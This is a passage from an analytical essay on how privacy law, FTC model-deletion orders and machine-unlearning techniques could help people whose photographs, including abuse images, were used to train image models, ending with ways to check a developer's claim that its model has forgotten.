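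In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition. The package would also let developers rely on legitimate interest when they develop AI. If sensitive data got into a training set or a model despite efforts to keep it out, the developer would have to remove the data it found. If that took disproportionate effort, it would have to prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching anyone else.

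Data about someone's sex life is sensitive, so the proposed rule could cover many intimate images shared without consent. A developer who collected such images may be in a much worse position under current law. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and can't separate them when it collects them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. There are exceptions, and a developer could reply that it was able to separate the images, but then it would have to explain why it hadn't. The proposed rule would replace this with a duty to make an effort.

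### People the right does not reach

The GDPR protects identifiable people, but a photograph can gravely wrong someone nobody can identify. A picture of a woman's body without her face may be personal data while it is in a folder with her name on it. Once the name is gone, a company may have good grounds for saying it can't tell whose picture it is. Benn would say the picture is still of her, because a camera recorded her body, but under the legal definition it is personal data only if someone could find out who she is.

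People who are identifiable may have to prove it to use the right. A survivor who asks whether a model contains her photograph might have to give the company a copy to compare, and no survivor should have to send strangers a picture of her abuse. Authorities could spare her this by acting without a request and working with a hotline that already has digital fingerprints of the images.

The regulation doesn't cover the dead, though member states may pass their own rules about them. When a survivor dies, her right to have her pictures erased ends unless national law lets her family exercise it. The people in the Pernkopf plates would have had no claim under the regulation either.

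Even for a living survivor whose name everyone in the case knows, the right to erasure covers only "personal data concerning him or her". If a general model can still reproduce the portraits of sixty other people, it isn't anonymous and its owner has to comply with the GDPR. But if nothing about her can be recovered from the weights, they contain no personal data of hers to erase. She could still complain about the unlawful training to the authority, which could consider ordering the developer to erase the model. The authority would then have to explain why the developer should lose the model when a fine would punish the training just as well.

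## OkCupid, Clarifai and orders to delete models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete models they built from wrongly obtained data. Lawyers call this model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. Unlike the European right to erasure, it applies even if the model no longer contains anyone's data, so it might help a survivor whose photograph left no trace in the weights. But in a 2026 case about photographs from the dating site OkCupid, the FTC did not ask for any models to be deleted. Clarifai, which held the models, says it deleted them anyway.

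### Three million photographs

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, wrote to Maxwell Krohn, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid. Zeiler said Clarifai was collecting data and OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount" of it, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that OkCupid then gave Clarifai nearly three million user photographs, along with demographic and location data. Clarifai paid nothing, the two companies signed no contract, and OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the pictures. The FTC says OkCupid shared the data because OkCupid's founders had all invested in Clarifai.

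OkCupid's privacy policy said that it shared personal information only with service providers, business partners and sister companies, or where the law required it. It promised to tell users and let them opt out before sharing with anyone else. Clarifai was in none of these categories, and OkCupid did not tell its users about the sharing. That November the FTC sent OkCupid questions in an unrelated investigation. The company answered that it had not shared users' personal information with outsiders unless the information was anonymised or combined with other people's, according to Magistrate Judge G. Michael Harvey's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Match Group, Inc* (2023).

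In July 2019 the New York Times reported that Clarifai had built a face database from OkCupid pictures. OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information was false. By the end of the month its owner, Match Group, had written to Clarifai demanding that it destroy any profile pictures it had copied and any derivative works. Match also told Clarifai to stop accessing its systems, which suggested that Clarifai had taken the pictures itself. The FTC later alleged that OkCupid had given them to Clarifai.

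The FTC began investigating because of the article. It told Match about the investigation in February 2020, demanded documents in March, and spent the next two years arguing about which ones Match could withhold. In May 2022 it went to court over 136 of the documents. The FTC filed its complaint and a settlement together on 30 March 2026.

### What the settlement required and what Clarifai did

Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid and an affiliate may not misrepresent how they collect, use, share or delete personal information. They must also report to the FTC and keep records. The order lasts 20 years from the day a judge signs it. It includes no fine or compensation, and it doesn't require anyone to delete anything or notify the people in the photographs. OkCupid and the affiliate neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the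 FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

The complaint seems to allege a continuing wrong, since it says that consumers "will continue to suffer substantial injury" from OkCupid's violations. The order, however, covers only what OkCupid may say in future. If the 2014 transfer was still injuring anyone in 2026, the most likely cause was Clarifai's use of the photographs and models, which the order does not address.

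The FTC's case against OkCupid brought in no money because the agency generally can't fine a company for its first violation of the general ban on deceptive practices. The Supreme Court also held in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the provision the FTC later used against OkCupid doesn't let courts award money to consumers. A separate lawsuit against Clarifai under Illinois's biometric privacy law failed in 2021. The court found that it had no jurisdiction because Clarifai had only two customers in the state and had earned seven cents from them, the National Law Review reports.

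On 7 April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, according to a document that Reuters saw. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photographs and had not shared the data with anyone else. The settlement did not require either deletion. Trahan called the news "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesperson dismissed the criticism as baseless and partisan.

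Lying to a federal agency is a crime, so Clarifai's certification is some evidence of deletion. But nobody has reported an outside check of the photographs or the models, and one would require access to Clarifai's systems. Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that versions of the models may also survive elsewhere, through licensing or in other models derived from them.

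### The Everalbum order

The FTC had gone much further in 2021. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever, which began grouping pictures by the faces in them in 2017. The app first used publicly available technology. JOLT Digest's *Everalbum, Inc* explains that the company then trained its own models on four datasets, made by combining users' photographs with public datasets. It sold the technology to businesses and governments under another name, eventually Paravision. It also kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

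The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete the photographs and videos of people who had closed their accounts within 30 days. It had 90 days to delete the numerical face templates of everyone who had not expressly consented to them, along with any models developed "in whole or in part" from app users' biometric information, which includes pictures of their faces. It had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement.

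The phrase "in whole or in part" means that a single user's photograph is enough to require a model's deletion, regardless of how much of the model's ability came from the public datasets. The definition makes no exception for models trained only on pictures of users who had agreed.

Everalbum said it had already deleted the data and the algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. The first evidence of deletion was again the company's own statement. But the order let the FTC demand records and interview staff, and after a request from the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, the agency promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report. The FTC has no comparable order against Clarifai.

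In 2019, before the Everalbum case, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused Facebook data, to delete algorithms derived even partly from that data. The order had little effect on the company because it had already collapsed, whereas Everalbum was still in business and had a product to lose.

Other orders followed. In 2022 Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 Amazon's home-camera company, Ring, agreed to delete models derived from customers' private videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had allegedly flagged innocent shoppers as thieves, agreed to delete its pictures and the algorithms built from them, and to tell outside companies that held the pictures to do the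 same. The FTC could have asked OkCupid to send Clarifai a similar instruction. This would have been little burden, since Match had made much the same demand in 2019.

The FTC now seems less keen on ordering deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that on the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open. The FTC's recent $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data didn't require deletion either.

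### Why a company should lose the model

The Everalbum order contains no explanation of why the models had to be deleted, because the company waived its right to findings of fact and conclusions of law. It also waived its right to challenge the order in court, so no judge reviewed the deletion requirement. Rohit Chopra, a commissioner at the time, gave the reasoning in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), writing that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He contrasted it with two 2019 settlements, in which Google paid $170 million over children's data on YouTube and Facebook paid $5 billion over its privacy practices. Both companies kept the algorithms they had improved with the data.

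Suppose a company lies to its users and trains a model worth $50 million on their photographs. If it pays a $10 million fine and keeps the model, it is still $40 million ahead, and its competitors will notice. An order to delete the model removes that gain but does little more. A company that expects regulators to catch it one time in five would still expect to profit, so deterrence also requires a penalty, which the FTC often can't impose.

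This argument applies whatever the weights contain. The law firm Skadden (2021) asked whether a company should be allowed to keep models that don't contain the data. On Chopra's reasoning it shouldn't, because the company gained from the deception either way. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* argues instead that an algorithm absorbs its data, so both have to be deleted. That is a good reason to delete a model of one named person, but a weak one for deleting a general image model, which retains almost none of its training pictures.

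Chopra's argument doesn't fit Clarifai well, because the FTC accused OkCupid of deceiving users, but Clarifai received the photographs. To justify taking the models from Clarifai, we would need a further principle about people who benefit from someone else's wrong, like the one Butt defends. That principle would be easier to apply here than in most cases, since Clarifai had asked for the photographs and paid nothing for them. No court has decided whether Clarifai knew that OkCupid was breaking a promise.

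A survivor of child abuse faces a different obstacle. The developer took her picture from the web without dealing with her or promising her anything, so she can't easily say that it deceived her. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, as it did with Rite Aid. To count as unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A survivor couldn't have avoided the training, and it is hard to see what benefit came from failing to check pictures against a hash list. But the law refers to injury to consumers, and she may never have used the company's products.

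### Whether deletion is too harsh

In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) accepts that the threat of losing a model can deter companies and that deletion can stop continuing harm. But Wilf-Townsend objects that the penalty may be grossly disproportionate, because the rule requires deletion however little the illicit data contributed to the model. The paper proposes that courts and agencies weigh the company's knowledge and blameworthiness, the hardship to each side, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

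On these tests, Clarifai has little ground for complaint. It asked for private photographs and took them without a contract, and it could train new models on the faces of people who had consented. Deletion also costs a company much less after it has used the models for years. If Clarifai's models dated from the mid-2010s, they were probably worth little by 2026.

For a general image model the objection is much stronger. Read literally, "in whole or in part" would require deleting a model over one holiday snapshot that a developer had obtained by deception. But if the remedy should only take away what the company gained, a survivor's photograph would justify taking almost nothing, since it barely improved the model. The argument about gain was made for companies that wanted the data, as Everalbum did, and no developer needed abuse images. A better reason to delete a model trained on them is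 that the developer skipped an easy check and shouldn't be able to proceed as if it had made one. That makes the developer's knowledge and the cost of retraining more important than the survivor's share of the data.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2026), the law scholar Christina Lee thinks that ordering companies to delete models is "often inappropriate". Lee distinguishes deleting a model because of how it was made from deleting it because of what it does, which is more like recalling a dangerous product. In both cases, one company may collect the data, another train the model and others build on it, so an order can hurt businesses that did nothing wrong and spare the one that did. Deleting the models in the OkCupid case, for example, did not directly hurt OkCupid, the company that broke the promise.

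Deleting a model can also hurt customers, such as a hospital or small business that relies on it without knowing where its data came from. A regulator could reduce that harm by letting the company run the old model until it has trained a clean replacement, with a fixed deadline. People in the photographs might reasonably dislike the delay, but it is much easier to defend than letting the company keep the model for good.

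Even a fully justified deletion leaves many harms unremedied. Clarifai may keep what it earned from the models and what its engineers learned by building them. Nobody has to pay the people in the photographs, or even tell them which pictures Clarifai had. Someone whose dating profile helped train a face-recognition system may never find out, and so can't ask for an apology. Deletion also doesn't undo any identifications that customers made with the system.

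### Weights that anyone can download

Everalbum sold the technology to its customers, and Clarifai says it never shared the OkCupid data. A deletion order is much less effective once a developer has published its weights. The Everalbum order binds the company, its staff, and people acting in concert with them who know about the order. It would not bind a stranger who downloaded a model years earlier and has no other connection with the developer.

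When Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, the official page disappeared but another user's copy stayed online, which suggests that an order in such a case could also leave copies in circulation. The order would still legally require the developer to stop offering the model and using it in its own products. It would also warn businesses that build on the model that its origins are in question. That warning might persuade careful companies to switch, but the order would have little effect on a man who keeps a copy at home to make abuse images.

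The Rite Aid approach, in which the company must pass on the instruction to delete, works only if the company knows who has the material. A developer can write to fifty customers who bought its model, but not to millions of strangers who downloaded it. It could still write to the platforms that host copies. The platforms would not have to obey an order against someone else, but they could then no longer claim not to know how the developer had made the model.

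Deletion also penalizes a developer less if it gives its weights away, because it may already have gained what it wanted, such as publicity or investment. Regulators would do better to act on these models before release, when there is still only one copy to delete. The FTC usually acts after the fact, and its OkCupid settlement came nearly seven years after a newspaper reported on the case.

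## Removing a person's images from Stable Diffusion

A deletion order destroys what a model learned from one woman's photograph, along with what it learned from billions of pictures that nobody complained about. Engineers in the field of machine unlearning have looked for a way to remove only her photograph. The field tries to change a trained model into what it would have been without the chosen data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the early interest to the European right to erasure, which many engineers took to cover trained models as well as stored files.

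### What it means for a model to forget

No single weight corresponds to a person's photograph, so nobody can confirm its removal by looking for missing weights. Researchers instead compare the model with one trained without the photograph. The comparison has to allow for chance, because training starts from random weights and uses the pictures in random order, so training twice on the same pictures produces two different sets of weights.

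*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by comparing all the models that might result. An unlearning method is exact if training with her photograph and then applying the method would, over thousands of runs, produce each possible model as often as training without the photograph would.

Approximate unlearning requires only that the two sets of results be close. The usual definition measures closeness with two small numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For any collection S of possible models, it requires that

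P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ S) + δ

U is the model after unlearning, and R is a model retrained without the photograph. Suppose S contains every model that produces a near-copy of her photograph from its caption. P(U ∈ S) is then the chance that the unlearned model does this, and P(R ∈ S) is the chance that the retrained model does, perhaps because it learned from similar pictures. The factor e^ε limits how many times as likely the unlearned model may be to do it as the retrained one. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so the unlearned model may be about 10% likelier. The last term, δ, allows for rare failures, such as one in a million. If ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

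The inequality must also hold with U and R swapped. Otherwise a model could pass by never producing anything like her photograph, and that noticeable gap would show that someone had removed it.

A developer can unlearn pictures approximately by starting from the existing weights and training a little more on the remaining pictures. Only a few pictures have been removed, so the best weights for the remaining set are probably close to the existing ones. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) explain in their review, *High-Dimensional Statistics*, that some information about the removed pictures may survive this, so developers add random noise to hide it. But most proofs that this works cover models much simpler than an image generator, and they call the fundamental limits of unlearning "largely unknown".

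A company could also meet the approximate standard without unlearning anything. Differential privacy, a way of training with added noise, limits how much any one picture can change the weights. If the limit is strict enough, the model is already close to one trained without her photograph. That would address her concern if she fears that the model will reveal the photograph, but not if she objects to a developer having used it. Bourtoule and colleagues do not count differential privacy as unlearning, because each picture can still have a small influence on the weights.

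### Retraining from scratch

Kale and colleagues argue that abuse images require exact unlearning, which strictly guarantees that the images have no effect on what the model produces. The simplest way to unlearn a photograph exactly is to remove it from the training set, discard the weights and train again.

Retraining the first Stable Diffusion would have cost about $600,000, and the developer would have had to pay again whenever someone found more pictures, as hotlines keep doing. A developer could collect requests and retrain once a year, but survivors could then wait up to a year. California privacy law gives a business 45 days to answer a deletion request, or 90 with an extension.

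Kale and colleagues point out that the people who want a model cleaned may also be unable to retrain it. Civitai, for example, hosted Stable Diffusion 1.5 but hadn't trained it. Platforms like Civitai and small companies with photo-editing apps don't have the training set, so they would have to persuade the original developer to do the work.

### Dividing the training set in advance

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper form of exact unlearning called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer has to prepare for it before training:

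1. Divide the training set at random into equal parts, called shards, so that each picture is in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange between the models.
3. Feed each shard to its model in slices, saving a copy of the weights before adding each new slice.
4. When the system is in use, give each input to all the models and combine their answers.

With 20 shards, only one of the 20 models was trained on the woman's photograph. If she asks the developer to remove it, the developer retrains that model on 5% of the data, which would cost about $30,000 at the price of the first Stable Diffusion. The developer can also restart from the weights saved just before her slice, which cuts the retraining for a single request by up to a third on average.

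If 20 people ask for removal at once, some of their pictures will probably be in the same shard. The chance that a given shard contains none of them is (19/20)²⁰, or about 36%, so the developer can expect to leave about seven shards alone and retrain on the other 13, which hold 64% of the data. Handling the requests one at a time would mean retraining on 5% of the data 20 times, which is as much work as retraining on all of it.

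If the training data is split into S shards, K deletions mean retraining on an expected share of about 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K of the data. With 20 shards and 60 deletions, that share is 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues found that splitting the data stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletion requests as shards.

SISA would therefore have done little for survivors whose pictures were in LAION-5B. LAION found 788 matches in the English part, so with 20 shards, almost every shard would have contained at least one match. To limit retraining to 5% of the shards, the developer would have needed about 15,000 shards of some 150,000 pictures each, and 150,000 pictures are far too few to train a good general image model.

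Bourtoule and colleagues suggest refining this method by grouping the data that people are most likely to withdraw. LAION's own classifier had rated almost all the matches in LAION-5B unsafe, so a developer could have put all the pictures with that rating in one shard. But a developer who suspects pictures strongly enough to isolate them should leave them out of training.

SISA also reduces accuracy, because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested it with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On two simple tasks, one using shopping records and the other photographs of house numbers, it was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in a thousand categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lost about 19 points. Starting each shard's model from one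 already trained on public data cut the loss to about four points on another task. That would help a survivor only if the public data contained none of their images, which can't be assumed, since LAION-5B was itself public.

All of these systems sort things into categories, so 20 models can vote on the answer, which they can't do for a picture. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) adapted SISA to producing artificial data by having each model produce some of it and combining the results. An image company could similarly send each request to one of its 20 models, but each picture would then come from a model trained on a twentieth of the data. It could instead average the 20 models' noise estimates at every step, which would take about 20 times the computing for each picture.

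Splitting the training data into shards might make memorisation more common. Stable Diffusion has about two bytes of weights for each picture in the English part of LAION-5B. A model of the same size trained on one shard would have about 40 bytes per picture, and models with more bytes per picture tend to memorise more pictures. Photographs of people who never request removal could therefore be less protected than they would be without sharding.

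### Cutting the link between words and pictures

Most work on image models has instead used concept erasure, which edits a model so that it stops producing a chosen subject. The method relies on how Stable Diffusion uses the words of a prompt.

Suppose someone requests a painting in the style of Van Gogh. A program called a text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers. The model starts from static and removes noise over several dozen steps. At each step it multiplies each word's list, c, by two blocks of weights to get a "key" and a "value":

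k = W_K c and v = W_V c

The model compares the keys with a list of numbers for each patch of the unfinished picture. The better a word's key matches a patch's list, the more of that word's value the model mixes into the patch. Engineers call this cross-attention, and *TRACE* (2025) describes the two blocks of weights as the place where words influence the picture.

To erase Van Gogh, an engineer chooses a harmless substitute, such as "a painting", and adjusts the two blocks so that the artist's name gives the keys and values that the substitute used to give. Let c_t be the target, c_s the substitute and each c_j a word whose effect should stay the same. In simplified form, the engineer replaces each block W with the block W′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

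|W′c_t − Wc_s|² + Σ |W′c_j − Wc_j|²

The first term is small when the target now behaves like the substitute, and the others are small when the remaining words behave as they did before. A computer can solve this directly, without pictures or training. UCE, which works roughly this way, is one of the methods that *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) examines.

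Other methods reach a similar result by fine-tuning the weights in many small steps. A third group of methods, also listed in *eval-unlearn* (2026), leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes each time the model makes a picture. That can work on a company's own servers, but someone who downloads the weights can run them without the intervention.

Concept erasure is extremely cheap. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on a single graphics processor.

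But redirecting a name is not equivalent to retraining. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Retraining without a photograph is removal, but redirecting a name is suppression and may leave everything the model learned from the photograph in the weights.

Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs of the character, and the model can produce something very like him. Similarly, if a developer retrained a model without a survivor's abuse images but kept pictures of her from school or social media, the new model might still be able to produce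 her face. A model can also often combine things it learned separately, so removing every abuse image wouldn't prevent it from producing new ones.

### How well erasure holds up

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) is the most thorough recent comparison of erasure methods. It applies five methods to Stable Diffusion, one subject at a time, and uses automatic classifiers to check whether the subject still appears. The 206 subjects include 50 celebrities, 79 everyday objects and seven kinds of unsafe content, such as sexual images, self-harm and hate.

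Erasing celebrities worked best. When asked for a celebrity by name, the original model produced that person about 90% of the time. After editing with UCE, it did so only 0.3% of the time, and two other methods reduced the rate to about 3%. The original model seldom produced the right person without the name, so redirecting the name removed most of its ability to depict them.

This result may not extend to a survivor whose abuse images were in the training data. Wei and colleagues chose celebrities whom Stable Diffusion could already depict reliably. It could do so because their names appear in many captions. A survivor's name is unlikely to be in the captions of her abuse images, so there may be no name to redirect. If the model learned anything about her face, it linked it to ordinary words, which an engineer can't redirect without damaging the model for everyone.

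The methods did much worse on unsafe content. The unedited model avoided producing the requested content 47% of the time, and the best method raised this to 81%. On everyday objects, the best method succeeded 98.6% of the time with plain requests but only 70.5% with the hardest ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that no current method can fully eliminate a concept.

The editing also had side effects. The edited models took two to ten times as long to generate an image, and a model edited to remove bicycles was also worse at generating motorbikes. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of this kind of damage to replacing every erased concept with the same neutral substitute, and reports that choosing a substitute to suit each concept preserved more of what the model could otherwise generate.

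Wei and colleagues used several classifiers in these tests, including NudeNet, to judge whether a picture contained unsafe content. NudeNet's dataset contained abuse images, so survivors' pictures may have helped to test a technique that is supposed to protect people like them.

Lu and colleagues tested whether concept erasure removes a subject from a model or only makes it harder to reach. Much concept erasure seems to do the latter. In tests on ten objects and three art styles, the researchers recovered the erased subject from several of the edited models. Some methods resisted recovery much better than others, but methods that looked thorough in one kind of test could fail in another.

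The more thorough methods damaged the model more. Classifiers recognised unrelated subjects in 75% of the pictures from the model edited with UCE, whose erased subjects were among the easiest to recover, but in about 52% for the two methods that resisted recovery best. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, from October 2026, also finds that methods built to resist recovery significantly damage the model's ability to produce other things.

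A company might reasonably use concept erasure, though imperfect, to make its service harder to abuse. The danger is that the company will describe the result as forgetting. Bogen and colleagues think regulators should expect reasonable efforts at unlearning, since perfect results aren't available.

### Forgetting a picture that nobody may hold

Many approximate methods need the picture that the model is supposed to forget. The simplest, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the model's error E on that picture. It changes each weight w to w + η ∂E/∂w, where η is the step size, while ordinary training would subtract the same term. This doesn't restore the weights the model had before it trained on the picture.

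Removal methods that need a copy of the image pose no problem for a holiday snapshot. To remove an abuse image this way, the developer would have to obtain the picture again and run it through the model many times, and developers generally may not lawfully hold such pictures. Doing so would also use the survivor's photograph a second time, again without her consent unless someone asked her.

A hotline that lawfully holds the pictures could perhaps run gradient ascent on a copy of the developer's weights. Hotlines aren't allowed to generate abuse images, but gradient ascent only compares noise estimates and doesn't generate any images. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, and no hotline is known to have tried this.

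Retraining avoids the problem because a developer can use a hash list to drop the picture without looking at it, and never needs it again. SISA does too, if the developer recorded which shard each picture was in. Concept erasure needs only words, which is one of its advantages here, though words may not be enough to pick out one survivor.

Bogen and colleagues note that a company may need to keep information about something in order to filter it out. A digital fingerprint of a known photograph is enough to block copies of it, but to block new pictures of a survivor, a company would need to keep enough information to recognise her face. Facebook faced a similar problem when it tried to stop intimate images from spreading without consent, and asked people to upload the pictures they wanted kept off the site so that it could recognise copies.

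Some of the newest research aims to make models forget a person without using the original pictures. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) adds a separate memory to models that judge attributes such as age group from a photograph of a face. The memory holds one entry for each person in the training set, summarising what the model extracted from that person's pictures. When someone asks to be forgotten, the developer deletes their entry and briefly retrains the model on the remaining data and a single picture of them. Once the memory was in place, this was up to 54.8 times as fast as full retraining.

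The single picture doesn't have to come from the original set, so a survivor could in principle supply an ordinary photograph of herself as an adult, and nobody would have to handle the abuse images. No other method discussed here quite allows this. But she would still have to give a picture of her face to a company that had already misused one, and a photograph taken 20 years later may not match what the model learned from images of her as a child.

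The developer must also set up the memory before any request arrives, so the method doesn't work on a model already in use. It also requires knowing which pictures show the same person. For a web-scale training set, the developer would have to sort the faces of many millions of strangers by identity, much as Clearview does, to protect the few who ask to be forgotten. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the entries are themselves sensitive and that they can't guarantee complete removal. They tested the method on models that classify faces, not on an image generator.

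### Copies that stay behind

Even exact unlearning removes only the pictures that the developer lists. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning when the training set also contains near-copies of the removed picture. They built three image datasets, one of them from handwritten digits, by adding slightly altered versions of chosen pictures. After unlearning a picture, they tried to reconstruct it from the model. Most methods left much of the picture's influence in place, and so did retraining from scratch, because the model could still learn from the altered versions.

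The image models tested were small, so the results don't show how much a near-copy would matter in a model trained on billions of pictures. But near-copies are common on the web, and exact fingerprints miss them, so a developer who removed only exact matches and retrained the whole model could still be training on a survivor's photograph.

Xu and colleagues treat this as a failure of unlearning, since the method is supposed to remove all of a picture's influence. But retraining succeeded by Bourtoule and colleagues' definition, because the new model was not trained on the listed picture. The disagreement hardly matters to a survivor, because a cropped copy of her photograph is also a photograph of her, and she objects to its use just as much. The developer should have used perceptual fingerprints to find and remove the copy too.

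Near-copies also reduce the savings from SISA. Some abuse images in LAION-5B appeared eight times. If eight copies of a photograph are scattered at random among 20 shards, they will fall in about seven of them, so removing the photograph means retraining on about a third of the data. The developer could avoid this by grouping near-copies into the same shard before training, or by deleting the duplicates, which would also reduce memorisation.

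It is harder to say where removal should stop. An abuser may have taken dozens of photographs on the same day, and a survivor would surely want them all removed. She might also want her school photographs removed so that the model can't learn her face from them, but these may show a whole class. Bogen and colleagues raise the same question about photographs in which someone appears only in the background. If the developer removes too little, the model can still depict her. Removing too much discards other people's pictures, though losing a few class photographs would hardly affect an image company.

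### What each method would answer

A woman whose photograph was in the training set could make any of five claims. The table shows what each method would do for her if it worked as intended and the developer had found every copy of her photograph.

| Her claim | Retraining or SISA | Approximate unlearning | Concept erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model contains her image | Answered | Answered, within the limits set by ε and δ | Left standing |
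| The model can depict her | Answered only if the model learned her likeness from the removed pictures alone | The same | Answered, if the method can target her |
| Developers made the model from her image without her consent | Answered for the new model | Doubtful | Left standing |
| Others are profiting from a wrong against her | Answered for future profits | Doubtful | Left standing |
| The holder refuses her request | Answered, if she asked for removal | Depends on what she asked for | Answered only if she asked for the model to stop depicting her |

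Retraining without her photograph is the only method that clearly deals with the claim about how developers made the model, because the new weights are not derived from the photograph. This holds only if the developer doesn't train the new model on pictures the old one generated, which could pass on some of what the old model learned. The developer still used her photograph once, and may owe her an apology or compensation for that. It also keeps what it earned from the old model.

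The same claim casts doubt on approximate unlearning, which is defined by what a model could have been made from, whereas a survivor's complaint is about what the developer actually made it from. Even Bourtoule and colleagues' stricter definition doesn't require retraining, as long as the developer can show that the model could have come from training without the photograph. If a contractor resurfaced a road that forced labourers had helped to build, so that nobody could tell it from one built fairly, it would still be the road they had worked on. This won't persuade someone who thinks the wrong ended with the training, but someone who thinks the wrong persists in the product shouldn't be satisfied by a close resemblance to a model trained without the photograph.

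Bogen and colleagues similarly say that suppressing outputs may not be a relevant remedy if the problem is that someone never consented to the use of her data. Blocking her name, for example, would not address that complaint.

Suppression matters a great deal to someone who mainly fears new pictures of herself. If a general model learned a celebrity's face from thousands of captioned photographs, she might prefer quick, imperfect erasure to a retrained model that could still generate her face because it was trained on other photographs of her. A woman whose abuser fine-tuned a model on her pictures doesn't need any of these methods, because the fine-tuned model has no innocent use and its holder should delete it.

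Whether a holder of the weights has refused a person's request depends on what the holder can do. A platform that only hosts the weights can't retrain them, so it doesn't refuse her by not retraining them. But it can stop offering the file. If a person asks the platform to stop distributing a model trained on her photograph, and it offers to erase her name instead, it has refused her request.

None of these methods changes the copies of the old weights that strangers have already downloaded.

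## Checking a company's claim that its model has forgotten

A survivor asks a developer to remove her pictures, and some weeks later the company writes back, "We have removed your images from our model." She can't see the training set, and if the company runs the model on its own servers, she can't see the weights either. The company may have retrained the model without her pictures, or it may only have deleted the files or changed how the old model responds to a few words. Clarifai's certification to the FTC about the OkCupid photographs left outsiders in much the same position.

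She, or someone acting for her, could ask for several kinds of evidence:

- training records, which list the pictures the developer used at each step;
- the model's outputs when someone tries to make it reproduce or depict her;
- membership inference, which tests whether a given picture was in the training set;
- the model's internals, meaning the numbers it computes on the way from an input to an output;
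- a cryptographic proof that a training run used only the data the company declared.

A model's outputs are the easiest evidence to get. But a few failed attempts to reproduce an image prove little, because a model that no longer produces it from its caption can still produce it from another input.

### Testing for one picture

Training lowers a model's error on the pictures it uses. If a checker adds noise to the survivor's photograph and the model estimates that noise unusually well, the photograph may have been in the training set. This test is the simplest form of membership inference. But some pictures are easy, and a model may do very well on a clear blue sky that was not in its training set, so any test will miss some training pictures and wrongly flag others.

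Average accuracy is a poor measure of a test for whether a model was trained on a particular picture. Suppose two tests are each run on 100 training pictures and 100 others. The first flags 10 of the training pictures and none of the others. The second flags 55 of the training pictures and 45 of the others. Both are right 55% of the time, but only a flag from the first is good evidence that a picture was used in training. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should report how many training pictures a test catches when it wrongly flags at most about one outside picture in 1,000. Most earlier tests did badly on this measure.

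Even a good test can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a test correctly flags 50% of training pictures and wrongly flags 1% of other pictures. If 100,000 people each submit a photograph, and the developer trained on one in 1,000 of them, the test flags 50 of the 100 people whose photographs were used. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 people. Only 50 of the 1,049 people flagged, or about 5%, had their photographs in the training data. Jane Doe, who alleges that xAI trained on pictures of her, would be in a stronger position if she had other evidence, because a positive result is more likely to be correct when the allegation was already likely.

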